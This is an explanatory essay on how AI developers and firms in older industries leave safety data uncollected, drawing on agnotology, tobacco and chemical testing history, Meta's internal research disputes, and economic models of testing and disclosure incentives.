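# Undone science and the strategic non-collection of safety data by AI developers

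## What undone science means and who produces evidence about AI safety

Undone science is research that some group says is needed but that others leave unfunded, unfinished or ignored. Sociologists developed the idea while studying disputes over pollution, chemicals and disease, in which residents or patients looked for studies of a danger and found that nobody had done them. The same problem arises with artificial intelligence, because most evidence about the harms of AI systems can come only from the companies that build them (developers). These companies hold the models, the usage records and most of the research money. If a developer never runs a test, keeps a log or studies a suspected harm, it has no findings or records to publish or hand over to a court.

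Some gaps in the evidence result from strategic non-collection, in which a firm chooses not to create data that might show harm. Many gaps have more ordinary causes, such as staff running out of time, lacking a good way to measure something, or nobody thinking of the question. Deliberate and innocent gaps can look identical from outside, but several literatures offer concepts for telling them apart.

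### Undone science, agnotology and strategic ignorance

*Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) defines the term as areas of research "left unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored" that social movements or civil society organisations often consider worth more study. David Hess, one of the co-authors, had earlier described the missing knowledge as what a movement would need to confront an industrial or political elite. The explanation is mostly structural. Research is expensive and elites set the agendas of public and private funders, so knowledge tends to reflect the interests of those who pay for it. Frickel and colleagues call this only a tendency, because funders differ, elites disagree among themselves and some projects need little money. A second definition, quoted in *Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine*, is closer to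 the AI case. It describes critics who try to document the risks of a technology and find that the research does not exist or has had far too little funding.

Anyone who calls research undone is making a claim that others may reject. Frickel and colleagues distinguish gaps that people think worth closing from "negative knowledge", which people think dangerous or not worth pursuing, and the same gap can be both to different people. For example, a minority of breast cancer campaigners saw environmental causes as a neglected subject, while most of the others saw them as a low priority. Activists, as well as industry, can discourage research. In interviews with 41 researchers at prestigious US universities, some said they had given up or avoided certain studies for fear of activists; one would not work with primates. Some science is also undoable. Campaigners against chlorine chemistry pointed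 out that regulators could never test tens of thousands of chlorinated substances one at a time, however much money they had. A critic who names a missing AI study therefore also has to show that someone could do the study and that the answer would be worth the cost.

Agnotology, the study of how people produce and maintain ignorance, deals more directly with motive. In the opening chapter of Proctor and Schiebinger's *Agnotology* (2008), the historian Robert Proctor distinguishes three kinds of ignorance. It can be a starting state, where nobody has yet found out, a result of selective choice, because attention to one subject means neglect of another, or a ploy that someone deliberately engineers and keeps up. For selective choice, Proctor draws on Londa Schiebinger's history of colonial botany. European traders brought home the potato and quinine but ignored the peacock flower, which women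 in the colonies used to end pregnancies. Possibly no one decided to suppress that knowledge. European governments wanted larger populations, so they had no use for the plant, and the ignorance then lasted without anyone's effort.

Much of what critics say about AI developers could fall under either selective choice or ploy. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) attributes the thin research on AI systems in everyday use to a conflict between profit and safety work. But *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) found that developers often overlook risks from human interaction, malicious use and misinformation, and that researchers overlook them too. A commercial motive can therefore hardly be the whole explanation, and shared habits of the field probably account for part of it. The catalogue also found a gap in attention to privacy and security that was specific to developers. What developers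 stand to lose may better explain that gap, though the finding does not establish this.

Strategic ignorance, in the narrow sense that matters most for a firm, means not knowing something because the knowledge would harm one's own interests. The sociologist Linsey McGoey, who introduced the phrase to the field, uses it more broadly. In an interview with New Humanist, McGoey defined it as the ability to exploit unknowns to gain or keep power, and contrasted this with psychologists' use of the term for a person's avoidance of uncomfortable facts. McGoey's definition covers institutions and includes preventing facts from emerging at all. The example given was Tony Blair, who as British prime minister pressed the attorney general to halt an investigation into bribery at the arms company BAE Systems. Stopping an inquiry early prevents it from producing findings, so people can go on assuming there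 was nothing to find.

McGoey adds that the most successful cases of strategic ignorance are the ones nobody can detect. This may well be true, but it makes the theory easy to abuse, because no firm could clear itself if a lack of traces counted as a sign of strategy. A charge of strategic ignorance needs evidence beyond the missing data, such as an instruction, a cancelled project or a change in what the firm records.

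### How non-collection differs from hiding, selecting and casting doubt

People often use "cover-up" for several practices that leave quite different evidence. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of most of them.

Four staff members at Meta told the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data on children using virtual-reality devices, which would be strategic non-collection if true. They also alleged that data had been deleted, and Meta has answered that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Concealment means withholding, altering or destroying evidence that exists. ExxonMobil, for example, produced very accurate projections of global warming in the late 1970s and chose not to disclose them. In selective reporting, a firm publishes only the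 favourable part of what it knows. Facebook employees published a paper linking one of the company's interventions to a large fall in hate speech, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published work by the company on interventions that failed. Manufacturing doubt means casting doubt on evidence that is already public, as cigarette makers did when they kept calling for "more research" to keep the question of harm open.

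An investigator has to treat these cases differently. An order to produce documents can uncover concealed data and complete a selective record. If the developer never collected the data, the same order will turn up nothing, or at best a message recording the decision not to collect it.

Carson Ezell and Benjamin Bucknall apply this kind of analysis to AI. Ezell and Bucknall (2025), in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, argue that developers may have incentives to "preclude, conceal, or distort" information about risk, and they sort the practices into four groups by what the firm controls:

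- generation: what research anyone conducts, and how;
- visibility: who sees the information, inside the firm and outside it;
- perceived credibility: how far people trust and how they interpret the evidence;
- acknowledgment: whether the firm recognises the risk at all.

The scheme draws on the histories of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals, as do the seven kinds of policy response that accompany it. It describes what firms could do and have done in other industries. An investigator can use it to decide where to look, but proof against any particular AI developer has to come from that developer's conduct.

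Generation covers non-collection, but also studies that a firm runs with little chance of finding anything. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of experiments in which people stop using a social media platform for a few weeks. If depression or extremism builds up over years of use, it is unlikely to reverse fully in that time, so a null result, even from an honest study, provides almost no evidence about long-term effects.

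### Evaluations, system cards and the four points of failure

Much of the formal evidence about an AI model comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or how it behaves. In red teaming, a related practice, testers attack a model to provoke dangerous or forbidden behaviour. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) recommends evaluating models for several sources of risk throughout their life, because new capabilities and risks can appear during development and after release. Developers report the results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests and safeguards.

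A system card is often the first thing an outsider reads, but it is limited because the developer picks the evaluations, runs them or hires someone to run them, and decides what to include. Readers will not learn from the card that a test was never run unless the developer chooses to mention it. A card written at release also cannot cover what happened once millions of people began to use the model. That information has to come from logs, the stored records of what users and the system did.

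Safety data can fail to come into being at four points:

1. Nobody runs the test. A developer may check whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon and never check how it treats a distressed person over several hundred messages.
2. Nobody keeps the log. A model working through software tools may take forty steps to finish a task while the system stores only the final result.
3. Nobody analyses the log. The conversations sit on a server, and no one counts those in which a user mentioned self-harm or in which a safeguard failed.
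4. Nobody retains the record. The log existed for thirty days, and then an automatic process deleted it.

Some of these failures are easier to repair than others. Unread logs are the easiest, because the data already exists. Anyone with access can run a missing test later, provided the developer has kept that version of the model. If no system recorded an event, or the record has been lost, the information usually cannot be recovered, and Proctor's remark that "research lost is not just research delayed" is literally true.

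The third failure deserves particular suspicion in consumer products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues observe that most industries must decide to gather data on the effects of their products, whereas many technology products collect it as they operate, and the companies constantly analyse it to improve the product and make money. A firm that studies its logs to learn what keeps users coming back would struggle to argue that studying them for harm was impractical. It could still argue that nobody had a sound measure of the harm. That is a better defence, and outside experts can check it.

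Deletion is harder to judge because people reasonably want companies to forget their private conversations, and Proctor counts privacy as a form of ignorance that liberal societies rightly protect. A fixed deletion period, set for that reason and applied to everything, is an ordinary trade-off even if it hinders research. A firm that shortens the period because staff expect the logs to show harm is engaging in non-collection, and one that deletes the logs after someone has found the harm is concealing it.

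### Why developers hold most of the means

Most of this work requires access to the model, conversations with real users, computing power and skilled staff, all of which developers have. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that policymakers and independent experts cannot assess the risks of advanced systems for themselves without information from developers.

Outsiders usually reach a commercial model through a paid service. The sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, writes in *Field Theory* (2026) that companies do not disclose training data, change models without warning, and can revoke access or price it out of reach. Computing costs are a further obstacle, because a rare failure may show up only after thousands of runs. Where a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that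 make it work, outsiders can run it on their own machines, but they still lack the records of users' conversations, where harm to users would show up.

Staff is the least visible of the four advantages. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, technology companies employ large teams of internal researchers, with budgets far beyond those of the best-funded academic laboratories. Non-disclosure agreements generally bind these researchers, who also need the company's approval to publish. As a result, the people best placed to notice that a study is missing are often not free to mention it.

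Researchers can still produce some evidence about AI safety without developers' cooperation. Nelson, working with the journalist Julia Angwin and the technologist Rina Palta, asked five widely used chatbots about US elections and found that the chatbots routinely gave inaccurate, incomplete or misleading answers. This method shows how chatbots answer the researchers' questions, but it cannot establish how many voters asked similar questions or what they did afterwards.

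Evidence from outsiders also meets resistance over its form. Frickel and colleagues describe residents near refineries in Louisiana who sampled the air with cheap devices called buckets. A bucket catches a few minutes of air, often during a flare or an accident, when pollution is worst. The state's standards used averages over eight hours or a year, so officials dismissed comparisons between bucket results and the standards. They were right that the two were not directly comparable, but their own method could not register the short peaks that worried the residents. The bucket results did lead Shell to begin extensive air monitoring in one town, Norco, but the company, like the state, measured long-term averages, so the question about peaks remained unanswered.

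### What cannot be known and what nobody has tried to find out

Developers can reply that some of the ignorance is inherent in the technology. Modern AI models learn their behaviour from data rather than having it written line by line, and even their builders cannot fully explain it. Nelson accepts that such systems may behave in ways their developers did not anticipate, but disputes the conclusions companies draw from this.

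Nelson calls the practice "algorithmic agnotology". In the abstract for a lecture on 9 April 2026, on Harvard University's page *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026), Nelson defines it as exploiting technical complexity to obscure accountability and to make digital systems seem naturally inscrutable. Nelson distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which more research could reduce, from stochastic uncertainty, which is inherently unknowable. Nelson argues that AI companies blur the two, and so present a strategic choice to remain opaque as a technical inevitability. In an earlier abstract, for the Tech Policy Lab's *Distinguished Lecture with Alondra Nelson* (2025), Nelson also listed selective transparency among the methods.

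The distinction is useful and can be taken further than it is in the abstract. Even when chance determines a model's individual answers, a tester can measure how often they are bad, for example by asking a chatbot the same question a thousand times and counting the bad ones. So a developer may be unable to predict what a chatbot will say and still be able to find out how often it says something dangerous.

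The claim about intent is less well supported. Nelson draws on company statements, media coverage and scholarly literature, which can show that firms talk about uncertainty in a misleading way, but not why they do so without internal records. A listener's account of another version of the talk, *When the black box problem becomes the default message*, also mentions unpublished red-team findings and internal monitoring logs. These already exist, so withholding them would be a matter of visibility in Ezell and Bucknall's terms. Only a narrower part of Nelson's argument applies to non-collection, which is that if people come to believe a question has no answer, nobody will ask why the developer did not investigate it.

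Governments usually wait for evidence before they act, so a developer that decides whether anyone gathers the evidence also has a say in whether the government ever acts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues themselves hold that a policy that threatens an industry's profits should follow clear evidence of harm, and should come only when good alternatives are lacking. That rule is sensible when anyone can gather the evidence, but it favours developers when they control the collection.

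In the dispute over chlorine, the North American system required the public to prove harm one substance at a time, while critics wanted the industry to show that particular chlorinated chemicals were both essential and safe. The critics lost, and thousands of little-studied compounds stayed on the market without regulation. Their alternative would have put harmless products under suspicion along with dangerous ones. Reversing the burden of proof for AI in the same way could require the impossible, because no finite set of tests can prove a general-purpose model safe in every use. But a government can require a developer to look for a specific harm without requiring proof that no harm exists. Unless it does, a developer that tests for the harm, finds it and publishes the result will look worse than a competitor that never checked.

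## Deliberate non-collection in tobacco, chemicals and social media

Companies in older industries faced that disadvantage long before AI developers did, and lawsuits and leaks have since made some of their internal discussions public. These documents reveal the most about Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, and less about the cigarette companies. For chemical makers, there is a government count of missing tests but no record of anyone's reasons. Much of what critics call a cover-up in these industries was concealment of existing results, which is different from choosing not to collect them.

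### The cigarette companies' understanding

The best-known tobacco example is a gentleman's agreement among the large US manufacturers not to do biological research on smoking (research on what smoke does to living tissue) in their own laboratories, and not to compete by presenting their cigarettes as healthier. Part of the evidence is a memo from early 1968 in which Helmut Wakeham, the director of research at Philip Morris, told the company's chief of US operations that the company needed its own biological research. SourceWatch's *Need for Biological Research by Philip Morris Research and Development* quotes Wakeham's belief that some major companies were increasing such work "in spite of previous arrangements within the tobacco industry".

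This evidence is indirect, and SourceWatch calls the agreement "rumored". But Wakeham mentioned the arrangements in passing to a senior colleague, as if the colleague already knew about them, so some arrangement probably existed. The memo does not establish the arrangement's terms or how many companies kept to them, and Wakeham evidently thought some had stopped.

Such an understanding makes commercial sense only if competitors share it. Without one, a company that could show its cigarettes were less harmful would have had a selling point, and its rivals would have needed their own research to answer it. Wakeham wanted to do research, but his stated purpose was to obtain facts that would "counteract" the conclusions of public health studies, so ending the understanding would not necessarily have produced trustworthy research.

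The companies also knew more than the agreement suggests. *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered* traces the industry's animal research back to at least the 1960s, when companies tried to identify and remove the chemicals that caused cancer. From the late 1970s, Philip Morris scientists tested possible additives on mice by having them inhale smoke or painting substances on their skin. In the 1980s the company routinely ran toxicology studies on rodents and refined its methods at an institute in Germany and a contract laboratory in Belgium. Philip Morris had also arranged to do biological research without acknowledging its involvement.

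The non-collection therefore consists of the studies that US laboratories would have run if the understanding had not existed, and nobody can say how many there would have been. Philip Morris's secret research abroad counts as concealment, but an investigator who searched only the US laboratories could easily have concluded that it had never been done.

The tobacco industry also manufactured doubt, which fits neither description. The US Department of Justice (2003) covered two examples in separate parts of its court filing against the manufacturers: public statements that denied the link between smoking and disease, and statements that discredited independent scientists. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry (1995)*, an introduction to a series of papers on leaked documents from the manufacturer Brown and Williamson and other sources, describes both strategies for avoiding product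 liability lawsuits and the manipulation of internal and external research.

Outsiders needed litigation to see most of this. Under a 1998 settlement with the state of Minnesota, six leading companies had to make millions of pages of internal records public, thirty years after Wakeham's memo. In the meantime, public health researchers could study smokers without the manufacturers' help, so the companies' silence may have slowed the science but could not prevent it.

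### The 1998 count of untested chemicals

In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checked what hazard data existed for chemicals that companies made in the US or imported in quantities above one million pounds a year. It looked for a basic set of six internationally accepted tests. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, the agency found the full set for only 7 percent of the chemicals and no toxicity information for 43 percent. Global Education Project's *Toxic Chemicals* gives the total as 2,863, so roughly 200 chemicals had a full set, 1,430 had a partial set and 1,230 had no data.

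The gap dated back to at least 1984, when a National Academy of Sciences study found that 22 percent of high-volume chemicals had the minimum data. The two studies may have used different chemicals and criteria, so the fall from 22 to 7 percent does not show that testing got worse. Chemicals in consumer products did better than average, but only a quarter of the 491 that children and families used had full screening data.

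Expense explains little of this, at least for the industry as a whole. Filling every basic data gap would have cost less than 0.2 percent of the annual sales of the hundred largest US chemical companies, according to figures that the Global Education Project attributes to the EPA. Expense may have been a bigger obstacle for a small manufacturer of one cheap chemical.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed companies to keep selling existing chemicals without first testing them. The EPA could order tests only if it found that existing data were insufficient, that testing was necessary, and that the chemical either might present an unreasonable risk or was reaching people or the environment in large quantities. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, called these findings "onerous". When the EPA relied on risk, it needed some evidence of danger before it could order the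 studies that would show whether there was any. A manufacturer with no data therefore gave the agency little basis for ordering tests.

The Environmental Defense Fund noted that the gaps were judged from the public record, and the EPA likewise described the problem as a shortage of publicly available data. Some companies may have run tests and kept the results private, so the 43 percent figure alone cannot separate missing tests from unpublished ones.

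It also cannot show intent. The law let chemicals go untested by default, so no executive had to decide against testing. In Proctor's terms, this looks more like selective choice than a ploy. Individual manufacturers may well have avoided testing because they feared the results, but only their own files could prove it.

### Project Mercury

Meta, called Facebook until October 2021, employed many researchers to study its users. Its files document studies that it completed but did not publish, studies that it stopped, and studies that staff say they could not begin.

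Meta stopped Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to find out what happened when people deactivated Facebook. After a week away, people reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (judging oneself against others). School districts later sued Meta and other platforms, and the result became public through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Horwitz (2025) reported the districts' account for Reuters in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*.

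The school districts allege that Meta cancelled further work and did not publish the findings. Internally, the company said that the "existing media narrative" had tainted the results. Some staff disagreed. The corrected Reuters report, in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), quotes one researcher who wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another worried that staying silent would resemble the tobacco industry's conduct.

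Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. In a fuller reply on its page *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, Meta says the participants already believed Facebook was bad for them and thought they felt better when they stopped using it. Meta adds that such findings are common in other deactivation studies and not particularly useful, and that the research had nothing to do with teenagers or Instagram.

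The objection about method is serious because people know whether they have left Facebook, and someone who expects to feel better may report feeling better. The remark about a media narrative, which the plaintiffs present as an excuse, could be the same objection, since hostile press coverage might have shaped what participants expected. But researchers can often improve a weak design, for example by recruiting people with a wider range of opinions about Facebook, so a flawed method is a better reason not to publish a result than to stop studying the question.

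The plaintiffs also allege that Meta, despite having this study, told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. The study would be weaker evidence against that statement if it did not cover teenagers. Reuters also removed a reference to Instagram that had appeared in the first version of its story. The underlying documents were not public when Reuters published, so readers could not check how Meta and Nielsen had chosen the participants.

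If the plaintiffs' account is accurate, withholding the result from the public was concealment, while cancelling the follow-up work was non-collection. Publishing the 2020 data now would not show what a better study would have found.

### The 2021 leak and Zuckerberg's email

On 14 September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on internal Meta documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen. In Meta's own research, 32 percent of teenage girls said that Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies. Legislators had already asked the company for its research. According to Fortune's *What Facebook is hiding from us* (2021), the company told senators that the work was proprietary and that confidentiality promoted "frank and open dialogue and brainstorming internally".

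The company's researchers had asked the question and obtained an answer, which the company then withheld, so none of this was non-collection. Its argument for confidentiality has some merit, since staff who expect to see their notes in a newspaper may stop writing candid ones. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta data analyst also defended confidentiality before a Tennessee jury in August 2026, testifying that the leak had shown how outsiders could misinterpret and misrepresent such research. Fortune's own summary made such an error when it stated that Instagram worsens a third of teenage girls' body image problems, which is not what the girls had said. Publishing the full study with its methods would have been one way to correct such errors.

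The day after the Journal's story, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, emailed senior executives about whether to "change our approach to research and analytics around social issues". New Mexico's attorney general obtained the email in a lawsuit over child safety, and a court unsealed it in early 2026. The Verge's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues* quotes the email. Zuckerberg thought Meta's competitors had avoided criticism by doing much less research. "Apple, for example, doesn't seem to study any of this stuff," he wrote, and later added, "This has worked surprisingly well for them."

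Zuckerberg also complained that Meta drew more criticism because it reported more child sexual abuse material, which made such abuse look more common on its platforms. To him, YouTube seemed to avoid looking for problems on purpose, while Twitter and Snap perhaps lacked the resources for this kind of research.

These remarks are good evidence of how Zuckerberg saw the incentives, but poor evidence about the other companies, because he was guessing about them from outside. The Verge notes that YouTube and Snap have published safety work. The email also did not order anyone to stop. *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) describes the question as whether Meta should stop researching mental health harms, which is stronger than the wording The Verge quotes. In the same email, Zuckerberg said that the company deserved praise for studying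 these problems and looking for solutions.

At least two executives favoured continuing the research. Javier Olivan, then a vice-president, called it "the responsible thing to do" but suggested limiting it to areas where Meta already saw a clear correlation between its products and a problem. David Ginsberg, another vice-president, largely agreed and thought the work was important for making a good product. Olivan's limit would have made new problems hard to find, because researchers usually have to study a subject before they can see a correlation in it.

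A few days later Guy Rosen, an executive who led work on platform integrity, set out a range of options with arguments for and against each. The mildest was to centralise the teams that studied highly sensitive topics and tighten access to their material. The most drastic was to disband those teams and hire outsiders as needed. Rosen described the list as preliminary.

The executives recommended centralising. They planned to announce the change shortly after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified to Congress. Mosseri objected that the news would leak and "make it look like I was hiding something", and Meta announced it before he testified.

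In this episode, senior staff put an option close to non-collection in writing, but the company chose a milder one that mainly affected who could see the research. Stone told The Verge that Meta is proud of its "transparent, industry-leading research" and has used it to introduce protections such as special accounts for teenagers. The company also says it still studies sensitive subjects, including teenagers' wellbeing. However, centralised control can reduce research if the people in charge start refusing proposals, and employees later alleged that this happened.

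### Virtual reality and the questions staff could not ask

According to Silberling's *Meta suppressed children’s safety research, four whistleblowers claim* (2025), Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive topics, including children, harassment, politics, race and gender, six weeks after Haugen's leak. The claim comes from current and former employees whose disclosures The Washington Post made public in *Meta suppressed research on child safety, employees say* (2025). The Post mentioned four people, but their lawyers, in Whistleblower Aid's *Multiple company whistleblowers expose Meta for repeatedly covering up dangers to kids* (2025), referred to six, who had filed disclosures with Congress and two federal regulators. Most of the allegations concern Meta's virtual-reality headsets.

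Some of it would be outright non-collection. Researchers had to avoid gathering information that might reveal children under 13 using Meta's headsets, according to *Meta Suppressed Research on Kids in VR*, published by Overturned, a newsletter critical of Meta. A letter from US senators, released by Senator Blackburn's office, quotes exhibits from the whistleblowers. One whistleblower wrote that several topics went "un-researched", including what bullying, grooming and body-image harms young people experienced in virtual reality. Guidance to researchers ruled out asking teenagers survey questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body concerns.

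AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports that company lawyers also screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research, and the whistleblowers allege that the aim was "plausible deniability". Vetoing a study before it begins is non-collection, whereas editing a finished report is concealment. The whistleblowers also allege that existing research was deleted or doctored, which is concealment too. The senators also write in their letter that Meta hid research using attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications with a lawyer out of discovery.

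On its page about the lawsuits, Meta denies that it blocked or altered findings about teenagers' safety. It says that since 2022 it has allowed about three dozen studies of social issues affecting young people, along with hundreds on other subjects involving them. It also says its lawyers help researchers comply with the law and keep summaries clear and accurate.

The approvals show that research continued, but not what the company refused. An outsider could judge that only by knowing how many studies were proposed, what the rejected ones were about and the reasons the company gave. Even with three dozen studies approved, the company could have had a firm rule against asking about grooming in virtual reality.

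Meta's privacy argument is harder to dismiss. US law restricts what an online service may collect from children under 13 without a parent's consent, and imposes duties on a service that knows such children are using it. A lawyer who tells researchers not to record a child's age may be protecting the child. The same instruction also keeps the company from learning something that would oblige it to act, and the wording alone may not show which purpose mattered. Restrictions on what researchers asked teenagers about dieting need another explanation, because that law does not cover people aged 13 and over. They may reflect concern about distressing vulnerable participants, but in that case a research ethics review should have recorded the concern.

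Later documents support part of the whistleblowers' account, though they concern Meta's work on teenagers more generally. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that filings made public in October 2026 show the company rebuffing internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science, critic of the industry and co-author of Bak-Coleman and colleagues' paper, discusses the same documents in *It’s now official, tech is the new tobacco* (2026). She writes that researchers were frustrated that lawyers were stopping studies of young people's mental health, and asked whether the legal team would approve a study with questions only about social support and positive outcomes. A judge had rejected Meta's claim that the documents were privileged.

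That question suggests the researchers thought the lawyers were worried about more than privacy or consent, since the participants would still be minors if the study asked about benefits instead of harms. But the researchers were guessing what the lawyers would accept, and may have been sarcastic. O'Connor does not report an answer. O'Connor's explanation, that lawyers stop such studies because of what they might find, is a plausible inference.

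Restrictions can also keep information from a company's own leaders. MLex (2026) reports that at a trial in August 2026, 29 US states showed the jury a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that lawyers were redacting critical information about teenagers' safety before it reached Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. In his testimony, Mosseri defended Meta's commitment to transparency. An executive who never sees a finding has less reason to ask for further research.

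There is evidence of a motive for only some of the studies that Meta didn't carry out. Egypt Independent describes a proposed internal audit that the company never did. Meta replied that it had done other research on the subject, which led to parental controls and default safety settings. Large companies often abandon proposals, and without a record of why Meta didn't pursue this one, the case doesn't support any conclusion about intent.

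### Signs of a decision not to know

The tobacco and Meta cases share several features that an investigator can look for elsewhere. The chemical count shows few of them because it doesn't record what manufacturers discussed. Any one feature may have an innocent explanation, but several appearing together in a firm's own records are stronger evidence of deliberate non-collection.

1. Someone inside the firm had already raised the question or proposed the study.
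2. The firm had the staff, data and money for the work, and did similar research on other subjects or in other places.
3. New limits on research followed soon after a leak, a damaging finding or a lawsuit.
4. Staff discussed what the results might cost in publicity or liability, or how little competitors were studying, more than whether the method was sound.
5. Lawyers or senior executives decided which questions researchers could ask.
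6. The limits applied to questions about harm but not to questions about benefits.
7. The firm later cited the lack of evidence in its own defence.

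## When not testing is the cheaper choice for a firm

The tobacco and Meta documents show people weighing what research might cost their company. An economist would set out the same choice as a comparison of two expected costs, where an expected cost is the size of a cost multiplied by its probability. Take a firm that already sells a product and could run one test for one possible harm. On money alone, it will test only if

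c + p·min(F, K) < p·q·L

where

- c is the cost of the test;
- p is the probability that the product causes the harm;
- F is the cost of fixing the product;
- K is the firm's liability if it knows about the harm and goes on selling;
- L is its liability if it did not know;
- q is the chance that victims can prove their case without the firm's data.

The left side is the cost of testing. The firm pays for the test and, if the product is harmful, either fixes it or keeps selling it and faces K, whichever is cheaper. The right side is the cost of not testing, which the firm pays only if the product is harmful and the victims can prove it. K is normally larger than L because juries punish firms that knew about the harm. K is not multiplied by q because the firm's own test results largely prove the case once a court makes the firm hand them over.

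In an invented example, c is $1 million, p is 0.2, F is $30 million, K is $120 million and L is $50 million. Testing then has an expected cost of 1 + 0.2 × 30, or $7 million. If victims have a 30 percent chance of proving their case (q = 0.3), not testing has an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.3 × 50, or $3 million. The firm saves $4 million by not testing, and testing is cheaper only if q is above 0.7.

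Testing would be cheaper for society as a whole. If the harm to everyone affected comes to $200 million, the expected loss without a test is $40 million. Testing and fixing costs $7 million, assuming that the test never misses the harm and the fix removes it. The firm ignores most of the expected loss because it would pay at most $50 million of the $200 million, and probably nothing. An expected penalty of $4 million for not testing would make the firm's two costs equal, and anything higher would make testing cheaper. A regulator could create a $4 million expected penalty by fining one in ten of the firms that skip the test $40 million each.

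Changing one figure at a time shows which ones matter.

| Change to the example | Cost of testing | Cost of not testing | Does the firm test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 | No |
| The test is free (c = 0) | 6 | 3 | No |
| The firm strongly suspects harm (p = 0.8) | 25 | 12 | No |
| Victims can usually prove their case (q = 0.8) | 7 | 8 | Yes |
| The fix costs more than K (F = 150) | 25 | 3 | No |
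| The fix is cheap (F = 5) | 2 | 3 | Yes |

Paying for the test would not persuade the firm to run it, because the firm wants to avoid the repair bill. Stronger suspicion doesn't help either, since it raises the cost of testing as well as the cost of not testing. The problem is worst in the case with the expensive fix. Even if victims could always prove their case, not testing would cost the firm only 10, and if a regulator forced the firm to test, it would rather pay K than repair the product.

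Managers rarely know p or q precisely, and many test out of conscience or professional habit. Showing that a firm would save money by not testing therefore does not prove that it skipped the test for that reason. The calculation is more useful for choosing which harms to investigate first, namely those that would be expensive to fix and hard for victims to trace.

### Why silence should give a firm away

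In the example, only lawsuits make ignorance costly, but customers could too. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxed apples who may say nothing but may not lie. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller knows how many are inside. If the label promises at least six, they conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box without a label is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, and a disclosure law adds nothing.

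Economists call this unravelling. The seller of the best product discloses first, the next best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the seller of the worst product stays silent. Paul Milgrom published the same result in the same year. If unravelling held for safety, the public could assume that any firm that published no test results had the worst results possible.

The argument that firms will disclose voluntarily because buyers treat silence as a bad sign often fails. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists the assumptions behind it, including that disclosure costs nothing and that buyers notice silence and draw the right conclusion. For instance, restaurants usually did not disclose their hygiene reports until regulation compelled them. Disclosure can also put people off a whole industry's products, and Dranove and Jin say this explains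 why even the makers of less harmful cigarettes kept quiet about long-term harm. Buyers also have to care about the harm, and they may not if it falls on someone else.

The assumption that matters most for missing tests is that buyers know the seller has the information. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that when the seller may not have it, a seller with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

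Suppose products from different firms do between 0 and 20 dollars of harm per unit, spread evenly around an average of 10. Half the firms have tested. Those with good results publish them, and buyers have to guess how much harm the other firms' products do. The only consistent guess is about 11.70 dollars. Tested firms below that figure gain by publishing, and those above it gain by staying silent. A firm that knows its product does 18 dollars of harm can sell it as though it did 11.70. Firms that never tested bear part of the cost, because buyers assume 11.70 for them too, although their products average 10.

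The harm buyers expect from a silent firm depends on how many firms test. If nine in ten had tested, buyers would assume about $15 of harm, but if only one in ten had, they would assume about $10.30. Silence is therefore safest in an industry where hardly any firms test. Mark Zuckerberg's remark that not studying social problems had worked well for Apple fits this pattern, if he was right about Apple.

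*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes firms that stay silent about bad results as riding "on the coattails" of firms that have not tested. These untested firms would like to prove their ignorance, but the paper assumes that no private auditor could certify it, because an auditor cannot find out everything a firm knows. A government has a better chance because it can demand documents and question staff under oath.

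### How compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

Requiring firms to publish whatever they find works for tests they have already run, but it may discourage new ones, a problem Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analysed in 1985. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings. Matthews and Postlewaite assumed that testing was free, so firms in their model could not save on testing costs by staying ignorant.

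Polinsky and Shavell analyze how disclosure rules affect firms that can pay to learn how harmful their product is. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm risks only the price of the test, because it can advertise a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. Under compulsory disclosure, a bad result reduces sales. Buyers who hear nothing also conclude that the firm has not tested, so they assume average harm, which would be 10 dollars in the example above instead of 11.70. Both effects make a test less valuable to the firm, so fewer firms test.

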